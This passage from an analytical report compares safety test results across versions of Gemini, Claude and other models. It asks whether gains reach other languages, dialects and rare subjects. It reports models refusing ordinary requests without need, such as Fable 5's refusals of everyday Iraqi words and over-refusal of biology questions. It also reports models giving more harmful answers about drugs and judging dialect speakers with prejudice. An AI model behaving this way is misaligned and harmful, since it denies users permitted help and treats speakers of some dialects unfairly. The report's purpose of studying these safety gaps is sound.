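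The Flash models form the longest unbroken line of versions, from 2.5 to 3.8. Adding up their changes gives a rough idea of the longer trend, although Google revised the tests between cards and warns against comparing results from different cards. From 2.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash, the changes add up to a gain of 7.2 points on the general test and 8.4 on the multilingual test. By that estimate, other languages had more than kept up by August 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September, then scored 5.4 points lower on the multilingual test. That single release reversed the result for the whole model family, leaving total gains of 7.6 points on the general test and 3.0 on the multilingual test.

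Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes safety in non-English languages as having "regressed slightly". The rise of 5.4 points is the largest in the table on either test. Whether it is slight depends on the starting rate. An increase from 40% to 45.4% would be modest in relative terms, while one from 3% to 8.4% would nearly triple the number of violations.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on 3.7 Flash, and Google DeepMind refers readers to the older model's card for its architecture and training data. Safety in other languages can therefore decline in a routine update, even when the model isn't entirely new. However, the largest imbalance in the table came with Gemini 3 Pro, which was not a modification of any earlier model.

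None of the nine comparisons covers models later than the Gemini 3 series. Google has since introduced Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to October 2026, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model in November.

### What the changes imply about the rates

A violation rate cannot be negative, so the rate before a fall must be at least as large as the fall, and the rate after a rise must be at least as large as the rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore violated policy on at least 10.4% of the prompts in the general test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on at least 5.4% of the prompts in the multilingual test.

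These limits allow an innocent explanation for the lopsided results of late 2025. Perhaps the older models already had almost no violations on the multilingual test, which left the new ones almost no room to improve. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a multilingual violation rate of 0.5%, a rise to 0.7% would be no cause for concern, but if its rate was 20%, other languages missed out on a large safety improvement.

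For the Flash models, the later model cards are evidence against the explanation that there was little room to improve. The multilingual rate fell by a net 8.4 points between 2.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, so if the test stayed the same, 2.5 Flash's rate must have been at least 8.4%. Gemini 3 Flash would then have had plenty of room to improve but did not. However, Google may have made the test harder, in which case the later falls could have come from new prompts that were not in the test in December 2025. For the Pro models, there is no later fall to use as evidence, so the explanation remains possible.

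The missing rates also make it impossible to compare relative gains, which can favour a different group from gains in percentage points. For example, the published changes for Flash-Lite in July 2026, 8.14 points on the general test and 0.92 on the multilingual test, would fit if the general rate fell from 10% to 1.86% and the multilingual rate from 1% to 0.08%. Violations would then have fallen by 81% on the general test and 92% on the multilingual test. The release that looks second worst for other languages in the table would have improved slightly more in those languages in relative terms.

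The languages in each test matter just as much. Google DeepMind describes the multilingual test only as covering "multiple languages" and does not say that the general test is all in English. If the general test includes prompts in other languages, or the multilingual test includes English, the difference between the columns understates the difference between English and other languages.

An average over languages can also hide gains in some languages and losses in others. If the average covers ten equally weighted languages, the rise of 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro could mean that every language got worse by 0.2 points, or that nine improved by 2 points each and the tenth got worse by 20. Speakers of that tenth language would have good reason to prefer the old model, but they couldn't learn this from the published figure. The multilingual gain of 3.6 Flash could likewise have come mostly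 from German and French.

### How much of this is chance?

Google publishes neither the number of prompts nor error margins for these tests, but we can estimate how many prompts it would take to distinguish each change from chance. If the violation rate is about 10% and each version is tested on an independent sample of prompts, a change of 5.4 points would require about 240 prompts per version. A change of 0.48 points, like 3.7 Flash's multilingual gain, would require about 30,000, and a change of 0.2 points would require more than 170,000. Testing both versions on the same prompts would lower these numbers, because differences between prompts would partly cancel out.

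It is therefore reasonable to take the larger changes seriously and treat those below about half a point as no change. On that reading, Gemini 3 Pro's safety in other languages stayed the same rather than declining, while its score on the general test improved a great deal.

Sampling is only one source of error. Google DeepMind expects its automated results to vary and has people review the flagged answers. These reviewers found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives, meaning acceptable answers that the grader had marked as violations, or not egregious. The same finding appears in the cards for the other releases, including 3.8 Flash. The rise of 5.4 points therefore probably did not bring many more dangerous answers in other languages.

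But grader error weakens the good results as well as the bad ones. If many flagged answers are false positives, part of a 10.4-point fall may only reflect the grader wrongly flagging fewer acceptable answers. A constant error rate would have a limited effect on the comparison, since it would apply to the old and new versions alike. Problems arise when a new version writes differently, for example with longer answers or more medical caveats, and the grader judges that style less accurately in some languages than in others.

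Specialists also tested these models by hand, deliberately looking for weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Google DeepMind reports that they found similar or better safety in 3.8 Flash than in 3.7 Flash. That seems to conflict with the multilingual test, but the card does not list the languages the specialists worked in. If they worked mainly in English, both results could be correct.

Some of the gains on the general test may reflect extra caution. The table below adds Google's test of unjustified refusals, which uses borderline prompts that a model should be able to answer safely. Positive numbers are percentage-point increases in unjustified refusals.

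| New model | General test | Multilingual test | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | +5.32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 |

The two models with the largest general gains also became noticeably more likely to refuse without good reason. Google DeepMind attributes the rise for 3.5 Flash-Lite to a greater tendency to refuse on sensitive topics. The model may have learned to react to sensitive wording in English but not in other languages. Speakers of those languages would then have received less of the added protection, but also fewer of the needless refusals. This explanation does not fit Gemini 3 Flash, whose unjustified refusals fell by more than 10 points while its general safety improved, yet its multilingual test score did not change. Refusal results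 for each language would help test the explanation, but Google does not provide them.

The one-sentence summaries in the cards are a poor substitute for the figures. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro outperforms its predecessor on safety, which is true of the general test. It makes the same claim for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both text tests show slightly more violations. No summary singled out multilingual safety until 3.6 Flash, so anyone who read only the summaries would have missed the difference between the two columns in every earlier release.

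### Claude models near the ceiling

Anthropic publishes actual rates with error margins, which solves one of the problems with Google's figures. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test with tens of thousands of prompts in multiple languages. Each prompt was a simple request that clearly broke the company's rules, and an automated grader judged the answer.

| Model | Harmless responses | Unsafe responses |
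|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.96% (± 0.22) | 1.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.99% (± 0.23) | 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.43% (± 0.30) | 1.57% |
| Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards | 98.76% (± 0.27) | 1.24% |

The two Sonnet models are practically tied, so there is no overall gain to compare across languages. Sonnet 3.7 already gave a harmful answer to only about one prompt in a hundred, so even a perfect successor could have improved by just 1.04 points. This is a ceiling effect, in which nearly every score is so close to the maximum that a test cannot distinguish between models, or between languages, that would differ on harder questions.

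The table also combines all the languages, and the card does not give the number of languages tested. If ten languages made up equal shares of the test, Sonnet 4's rate of 1.01% could mean about 1% in each, or 10.1% in one and 0% in the other nine.

Separate results for each language would rule out such an extreme case, but an uneven gain would still be hard to detect. With a tenth of the prompts, the margin of error is about three times as wide, so Sonnet 4's would grow from 0.23 to roughly 0.7 points for a single language. Measuring an uneven gain requires four rates, one for each model in each language, and their combined margin is about 1.4 points. The unsafe response rate is only about 1%, so even if one language lost all its unsafe answers and another lost none, the difference would fall within the margin of error. Matched prompts would narrow the margin somewhat.

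Small differences between languages on an easy test are weak evidence of equal protection. They do show that a model can recognise blatant requests in those languages, which not all chat models could do in 2023. According to Anthropic, the remaining failures generally involved subtle harmful intentions that the model missed. A weaker grasp of a language would probably matter most for detecting such intentions, so an easy test leaves out many of the cases most likely to reveal differences between languages.

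Anthropic's newer test pools results from seven languages. With the consumer site's system prompt, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both came too close to the maximum score for the test to show much. Running it without a system prompt is therefore a better way to look for uneven gains, although most people who use the consumer app never use the model that way. In that setting, Fable 5.1's unsafe response rate was 2.27 points higher than Fable 5's. If the seven languages had equal weight, the rise could be the same in all of them, or it could be 15.9 points in one and zero in the other six.

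Seven languages cannot represent the 78 low-resource languages in Migone's study. Good results in widely written languages would not show whether newer models improve as much in Igala or Javanese as in English, and the earlier evidence of a gap is strongest for those two languages.

Longer conversations can also show improvement when models already score near 100% on single requests. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety tests, that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful single requests in a test about elections. In the longer version of the test, another model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 87% of these conversations on Anthropic's consumer site, and Haiku 5.5 did so in 98%. This gain of 11 points is large enough to compare across languages.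 If the score for the same conversations in Hindi rose only from 87% to 90%, the difference between the two languages would be noticeable without tens of thousands of prompts.

The Opus 4 results also show how a more capable model can score worse on safety. Anthropic attributes the model's slightly higher rate of harmful answers partly to its greater ability in biology, and when the company reran the biology prompts, the extra safeguards blocked all the harmful answers. Similarly, a new model that writes Amharic well may give harmful answers that its predecessor, which wrote it poorly, could not compose. Its unsafe response rate could then rise even as it became more useful to Amharic speakers. This could explain some of the rises on Google's multilingual test, but testing the idea would require measuring each version's comprehension as well as its safety.

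### One benchmark, several generations

An outside researcher can avoid most of these problems by running the same prompts, with the same grader, on successive versions of a model. The MultiJail study did this on a small scale in 2023 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4. It found the same roughly threefold disadvantage for low-resource languages in both.

A constant ratio means that both groups of languages improved by the same proportion. If the rate of harmful answers in high-resource languages fell from 5% to 3%, for example, the rate in low-resource languages would have fallen from 15% to 9%. Both rates would have dropped by 40%, and the gap would have narrowed from 10 percentage points to 6. Because "about three" is rounded, the relative gains could have differed moderately. Still, the result suggests that low-resource languages remained at a disadvantage after the move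 to GPT-4, and that the disadvantage did not get much worse.

The 16 base models in the Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues would allow a longer comparison. Sorting their raw unsafe response rates by model family and release date would be enough to show whether, say, Swahili had gained as much as English from one GPT model to the next.

Image recognition researchers faced the same question earlier. For years, they had measured progress with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, and with harder variants of it. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) asked whether the progress also applied to ordinary household objects photographed around the world. A stove or a toothbrush can look quite different in Nigeria and in Sweden. They tested nearly 100 models, old and new, on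 two collections of such photographs.

Better models recognised more of the household objects, but they improved more slowly on these than on the field's standard tests of robustness. For a given rise in accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy on the standard tests rose up to 2.5 times as much as on the photographs from around the world. The difference in accuracy between regions also more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, as accuracy rose less in the worst-served regions.

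Safety may not follow the same course. A model learns to recognise objects from its training images, whereas refusing harmful requests is partly a habit that developers instil afterwards, and they can add more examples in Hausa. Safety also gets worse between versions more easily than object recognition does. The figures for Gemini look much less regular than a steady lag.

The method still works well here, however. A researcher can plot one point for each version of a model, with its unsafe response rate in English on one axis and its rate in another language on the other. Suppose five successive versions have rates of 12%, 9%, 6%, 4% and 2% in English, and 20%, 19%, 17%, 16% and 15% in Swahili. A straight line through the points has a slope of about 0.5, so each drop of one percentage point in English has come with a drop of about half a percentage point in Swahili. A slope of 1 would mean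 that both rates fell by the same number of percentage points. One unusual release, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, would shift the line somewhat but would be less likely to decide the result by itself than in a comparison of two models.

The plot needs actual rates from an unchanged test, so the Google figures can't be used for it. It also works badly once the English failure rate nears zero, because that rate then has almost no room to fall, and further progress in Swahili would make the line almost meaningless. The test should be hard enough that even the newest model fails a fair share of the English prompts.

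Richards and colleagues used pictures of objects that people in each region own, rather than American pictures altered to look foreign. The nearest equivalent for safety is a set of requests written by native speakers, like Said and Sani's prompts in Hausa. Translated requests are easier to match across languages, but they mostly measure whether a model handles English speakers' concerns in another language. A researcher could include both kinds and plot the results separately.

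Once a company withdraws an old model from its services, nobody outside the company can test it. Researchers who want to compare a closed model with its successor therefore need to run the old version while it is still available, or save its answers so that the same grader can later mark both sets.

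## Do the gains reach speakers of non-standard dialects?

It is hard to say, because researchers have rarely, if ever, published unsafe response rates for an old and a new model in both a dialect and the standard language. Most studies cover a single generation of models. In these studies, some safeguards block harmless messages in dialect and others miss harmful ones.

The clearest evidence about change over time concerns racial prejudice. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models became much more positive about African Americans when a prompt named them, but not about people who write in African American English.

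### Why dialects are a separate test

When a model fails in Igala, it may not understand the language. That explanation is weaker for a dialect, which usually shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with a standard language that the model knows well. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 systems on standard Arabic and on an Iraqi track, using questions that native speakers wrote for the purpose. Most systems scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi track. However, a third of the Iraqi score comes from extracting details from official letters, a task that the standard track lacks and on which no system scored above 56.4, so the lower scores don't necessarily show poor comprehension of the dialect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 must have answered at least 99% of the questions about Iraqi words and Iraqi life correctly.

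Small models did much worse, so poor comprehension may still explain some of their failures. For the strongest models, bias becomes a more likely explanation. People often guess a writer's race, class or education from dialect, and a model that learned from human writing may do the same. It could fully understand a message and still treat it as more hostile or suspicious than the same message in the standard language.

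### Seven everyday Iraqi words

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 100 on the standard Arabic track. On the Iraqi track it refused seven questions about ordinary words, including those for "now", "good", "children" and "tea house". It returned only a refusal notice with the category "cyber" and an explanation mentioning restrictions on cyber content. It refused the same seven questions in three separate runs. None of the other 26 systems refused anything, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from the same family.

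These refusals explain why Fable 5 came only sixteenth overall. It scored 77.3 on the 150 questions of the Iraqi track, and seven more correct answers would have raised that to 82.0, the same score as Opus 5.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest that Anthropic calibrated the model's safety behaviour on data with too little dialect, so ordinary Iraqi words looked like anomalies. The empty replies and the "cyber" label point more specifically to one of the extra classifiers that screen Fable 5's traffic, because a model that has learned to refuse normally writes a refusal. Running the same questions on Mythos 5, which is the same model without those classifiers, would test this. If Mythos 5 answered them, the fault would lie in the screening and not in the model.

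An upgrade could also help in one variety and hurt in another. A programmer who replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Fable 5 would have gained 2.5 points (one question) on the standard track and lost 6.3 on the Iraqi track. Fable 5 isn't a direct successor to Sonnet 4.5, though, so this isn't a clean comparison. People who use Anthropic's own apps may have lost less, because an older model answers flagged requests there.

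Seven refusals are too few to prove that dialect was the cause. Six of them were among the 50 Iraqi comprehension questions, while the standard track had only 20 questions of that kind. If Fable 5 had refused six of those 70 questions at random, there would be a 12% chance that none of the six was in standard Arabic. To test for a dialect effect, a researcher could ask what the standard Arabic words for "now" and "good" mean, in the same format, and see whether Fable 5 refused those too.

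The benchmark also cannot yet show whether models answer harmful requests in Iraqi Arabic that they should refuse. Some of its 50 safety items test this, but human judges have not finished scoring the answers.

### Harmful requests in five Arabic dialects

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) looked for that opposite error in other dialects in *SalamahBench*. They gave Arabic models such as Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1 a set of 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic.

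The paper's main measure, Dialect Shift, is the change in a model's unsafe response rate when the prompts move from standard Arabic to a dialect, averaged over 12 categories of harm. A second measure, the deviation, subtracts that average from the change in one category. If a model's unsafe response rate rises by 3 percentage points on average but by 10 points on privacy, the deviation for privacy is 7 points.

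Models that were safer than others in standard Arabic were mostly safer in the dialects too. But a model's score in standard Arabic did not predict whether it would become more or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. A buyer could use a standard Arabic test to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often the chosen one would give unsafe answers in Moroccan Arabic.

### Filters that err in different directions

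Screening errors also occur in English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited safety filters for programs that generate images from written prompts. They started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American English, Chicano English, colloquial Singaporean English (Singlish), Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 matched prompts.

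The table shows the percentage of prompts that three text filters flagged. NSFW-T and LatentGuard come from outside researchers and developers, and the third, OpenAI's Moderation API, is a commercial service.

| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless prompts | LatentGuard, harmless prompts | LatentGuard, harmful prompts | OpenAI, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
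| African American | 32.4 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. OpenAI's filter almost never flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English, especially in Jamaican English.

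LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English, which Kim and colleagues describe as over-flagging even though the filter is supposed to catch such prompts. The problem is with harmless prompts, which it wrongly flagged about twice as often in African American and Singaporean English as in standard English. In Chicano English, it caught more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones than in standard English.

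The researchers tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect itself or to any unusual text. They added random typing errors to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The typing errors barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so its false alarms in African American and Chicano English were not a reaction to unusual text in general. Typing errors explained more of the effect on OpenAI's filter. Its detection rate fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, but typing errors alone lowered it by 2.8, leaving 1.8 points for the dialect itself.

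Machine translation weakens the evidence, particularly for the largest result. On the researchers' similarity scale, a harmless prompt and its Chicano version scored only 0.61 on average, compared with 0.56 for two different harmless prompts from the same category. GPT-5.4 may have changed what some of those prompts described, or the similarity program may handle dialect badly. When the researchers had another model translate the prompts back into standard English, they found little change in meaning or toxicity, but no native speakers checked the prompts.

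The researchers also tested OpenAI's filter in German and Arabic. It flagged 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False alarms on harmless prompts did not change noticeably in either language. The typing-error control covered only English, so part of the drop in Bavarian could come from unusual spelling.

The image generator itself, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced about equally harmful images whatever the dialect. But PromptGuard, a safeguard that modifies the text input, apparently spoiled between 40% and 50% of harmless images for dialect prompts, compared with about 20% for standard English. Another safeguard, which steers the image during generation, spoiled about 1% or fewer for standard English and every dialect.

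A small amount of dialect in the training data may be enough to prevent the false alarms. The researchers trained filters on the same base model as NSFW-T. When all the training examples were in standard English, the false alarm rate in dialect differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the examples were in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and the test examples, so a filter could do well by learning how GPT-5.4 writes, and messages from real speakers would be a harder test.

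### A doubtful drop in refusals

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report that dialect nearly eliminates refusals, which would be a serious lack of caution. Their figures don't support this for African American English.

The researchers asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some instructions were in African American English or Singlish, and others were in standard English, with or without a statement of the user's race or nationality. Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma.

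Gemma refused 4.5% of the time with the plain standard English instruction and 0.8% with the Singlish one. The rate with the African American English instruction was 5.4%, but its difference from standard English is small enough to be chance. When the user stated an identity, the rate was between 18.8% and 28.9%. The large drop in refusals that Haq and Saldías describe is mostly a drop from these higher rates.

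Almost 98% of these "refusals" were also not refusals in the usual sense. Gemma typically asked for the full prompt, perhaps because an unfinished sentence looked like a mistake. Only 38 of 13,206 replies declined the task outright. The requests were also harmless, so answering them doesn't indicate weak safeguards.

Only the instruction in this experiment was in dialect, and each dialect had one version of it. The sentence that Gemma had to complete stayed in standard English. The result for Singlish may therefore reflect one particular wording, and the experiment cannot show how a model responds when someone writes a whole harmful request in dialect.

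### Prejudice that dialect triggers

A model can also mistreat dialect speakers without refusing anything. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English. They measured which descriptions and decisions the models associated with the writers. In one version of the test, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning.

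The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English.

The researchers then tested whether two common ways of improving models reduced the prejudice, starting with making them larger. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and less prejudiced when a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, but they were more prejudiced against people who wrote in the dialect.

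The second was human feedback, a form of safety training in which people's ratings of answers guide the model. GPT-3.5 had this training, but GPT-3 did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the adjectives that the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For writers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Open prejudice therefore fell much more than the prejudice triggered by dialect. This is only one pair of models, though, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

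Stereotyping may have worsened from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers of several varieties of English rate answers from both models. GPT-4 understood the speakers better than GPT-3.5 did, but its stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher.

Tests still find prejudice against African American English in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in that dialect, by 31 percentage points on average. They were also 15 points more likely to call a message angry and 9 points more likely to call it toxic.

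The largest difference, 77 points, was on whether the text had a professional tone, but that partly depends on how formal the writing is, so the ratings of hireability and toxicity are better evidence of prejudice. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg made by adding features of African American English to standard sentences.

When a typically Black name was the only clue to race, all 19 models rated the person slightly more hireable than someone with a typically white name, by 3 points on average. Developers may have trained models to avoid discrimination by name, which is easy to test for, without doing the same for dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the same difference between dialect and other clues to race.

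Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, complicate that account. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated tweets in African American English worse, and the difference generally grew when the models were given both versions of a tweet together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. Labelling each tweet's dialect often made the difference larger still. Hofmann and colleagues had found less prejudice when the prompt explicitly named a group of people, but both results could be right, because the dialect labels drew attention to the writing instead.

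Abdullah and Orji extended the test to Nigeria with ten open models. The models were roughly 17% more likely to use negative housing-related adjectives, such as "shady", for writers of African American English than for writers of standard American English, and 13% more likely for writers of Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15% less likely to do so for writers of standard Nigerian English. These differences are small, only modestly larger than those from changing a trivial detail such as a favourite colour.

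The varieties that the models predicted worst also got the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. Scarce training text could explain this, but with only four varieties, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Models also tend to predict machine-written text well, and a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, while the African American ones were real tweets.

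None of these studies measures how the size of the prejudice changes across several versions of one model. Törnberg tested models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and all of them marked down writers of African American English. The penalty therefore persisted in the newer models, though it may have grown or shrunk.

### Too much refusal, too little, or both?

Dialect can make a safety system block too much or too little, and the evidence is stronger for filters than for chat models. NSFW-T blocks too many harmless prompts in some dialects, and OpenAI's filter misses slightly more of the harmful ones. Fable 5's refusals of Iraqi words are probably another case of over-blocking. The Arabic results suggest that whether dialect makes a chat model refuse harmful requests more or less often depends on the model. The prejudice studies don't directly measure refusals of harmless or harmful requests,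 but a model that rates African American English as more toxic would probably block too much if used as a filter.

The two errors can also cancel out in the overall block rate. Suppose a filter receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages in both the standard language and a dialect. In the standard language it blocks 90 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones, and in the dialect it blocks 80 and 20. It blocks 100 messages either way, but in the dialect it blocks twice as many harmless messages and lets through twice as many harmful ones.

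## Do the gains reach uncommon subjects and local forms of harm?

Progress on common types of harm does not reliably carry over to others. One of Anthropic's newer models gave harmful answers about illegal drugs much more often than an earlier model, but it also refused more requests for malicious code. There is less evidence about harms specific to one country. The main studies each test a single generation of models, and their results conflict on whether local detail makes models less safe.

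### One subject behind a lower score

Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on single harmful requests. According to the Mythos Preview system card, the newer model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of them and Opus 4.6 to 99.27%. Anthropic attributes the decline almost entirely to requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately to more than 25% of these, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6.

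A failure that large in one subject barely changes the average. Later versions of the test cover 16 policy areas. If drug prompts made up a sixteenth of the test, a 20-point rise in their failure rate would raise the overall rate by only 1.25 points, close to the actual rise of 1.43 points.

Anthropic had only just added drugs as a category. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19% on a harder English test that left drugs out. With the old list of subjects, the new model would have looked about as safe as the old one.

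However, drugs are a common subject, so this is weak evidence that models neglect subjects with little text. The problem seems to be deciding which drug requests to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a later model, still gives specific advice on using drugs when it judges that the person will take them anyway. This is a form of harm reduction, which aims to make drug use safer rather than prevent it. A model could recognise every drug request and still answer more of them than its predecessor because it weighs the benefits differently.

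Later models improved on drugs and then got worse again. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, drugs were the weakest area for Opus 4.7, and the new model scored about 10 points higher there. Its overall harmless response rate rose by only 0.55 points, from 97.43% to 97.98%. If drugs made up a sixteenth of the test, they would account for the whole gain, and the other 15 areas would not have improved on average. Opus 5 then scored 96.34%, against 97.46% for Opus 4.8 on the same test, a drop Anthropic attributes mainly to drugs and disordered eating.

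Anthropic keeps revising the test, so scores from different cards don't form a single trend. For example, Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, 97.23% and 95.86% in three different cards.

### The same decline in seven languages

The Mythos Preview card also gives rates for each language, and it is one of the few sources to do so for both an older and a newer model. The table shows percentages, except for the change, which is in percentage points.

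| Language | Unsafe, Opus 4.6 | Unsafe, Mythos Preview | Change | Over-refusal, Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.63 | 2.36 | +0.73 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Arabic | 0.29 | 2.10 | +1.81 | 1.09 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 2.47 | +1.83 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.84 | 2.22 | +1.38 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 1.94 | +1.53 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Korean | 0.49 | 1.99 | +1.50 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
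| Russian | 0.80 | 2.03 | +1.23 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Mythos Preview performs about equally well in all seven languages, as Anthropic notes, but safety declined least in English compared with Opus 4.6. Unsafe answers became about seven times as common in Arabic and about 1.4 times as common in English. Testing only the new model would have shown almost no safety gap between languages and missed the uneven decline.

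The 1.08-point difference between the Arabic and English changes is probably not due to chance. If each language had a seventh of the prompts, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.5 points.

The over-refusal columns suggest an explanation. Opus 4.6 was more cautious in the other six languages than in English, giving fewer harmful answers and refusing at least as many harmless requests. Mythos Preview lost most of that extra caution. The table doesn't separate drugs from other subjects, so it can't show whether the extra caution applied mainly to drug requests.

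### Health

On disordered eating, a more specialised subject, newer models have also sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both gave harmless responses more often than the models before them. Opus 5 then did worse than Opus 4.8, partly because it sometimes gave personal numerical targets to people who had described an eating problem. Opus 5.5 did worse still, with a harmless response rate of 95.64% against 96.89% for Opus 5, according to Anthropic. On Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt applies, the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 was within the margin of error. Scores on clear-cut requests stayed at the maximum over the same period, with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both scoring 100% on single harmful requests about child safety.

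Longer conversations about suicide and self-harm are harder for the models. For each model, the table shows the share of these conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, and its harmless response rate on all single requests. Each row comes from one system card, and all the tests ran without a system prompt.

| Older and newer model | All single requests | Self-harm conversations |
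|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 97.43% to 97.98% | 44% to 58% |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | 95.86% to 97.09% | 70% to 54% |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 97.46% to 96.34% | 61% to 69% |

In two of the three rows, the overall score and the self-harm score moved in opposite directions. But none of the three self-harm changes is large enough to rule out chance, because the scores have margins of error between 9 and 14 points, which imply only about 50 to 100 conversations per model. A test of this size could miss a serious decline on a rare subject, even when the overall score is accurate to a fraction of a point.

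The system prompt matters more here than the choice of model. With the consumer site's prompt, Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5, behaved appropriately in 96% of the conversations.

New versions can also become too cautious about particular subjects. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 needlessly refused requests about biological research much more often than Opus 4.6 did. On a test of social bias, Opus 4.8 answered "cannot be determined" more often than Opus 4.7 when the passage contained the answer. Accuracy on these questions fell from 81.3% for Opus 4.7 to 72.1% for Opus 4.8, and the drop was largest for questions about disability and nationality.

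### Tasks that use tools

Models increasingly act as agents, running code or operating a computer instead of only answering questions. A model that declines to describe a crime in a chat might still carry out the steps as a series of routine tasks, so agent tasks are a separate test of whether safety training carries over.

Among Anthropic's small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of malicious coding requests and Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%. On harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, refusals rose from 58.9% to 82.6%. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7%, so the coding gain didn't come just from greater caution. The coding test has only 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, so the gain is equivalent to refusing about 11 more requests.

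Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

Mythos Preview shows the sharpest contrast between subjects. It became much more permissive about drugs but stricter about malicious software. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to its system card, the model refused 96.72% of malicious coding requests, compared with 83.31% for Opus 4.6.

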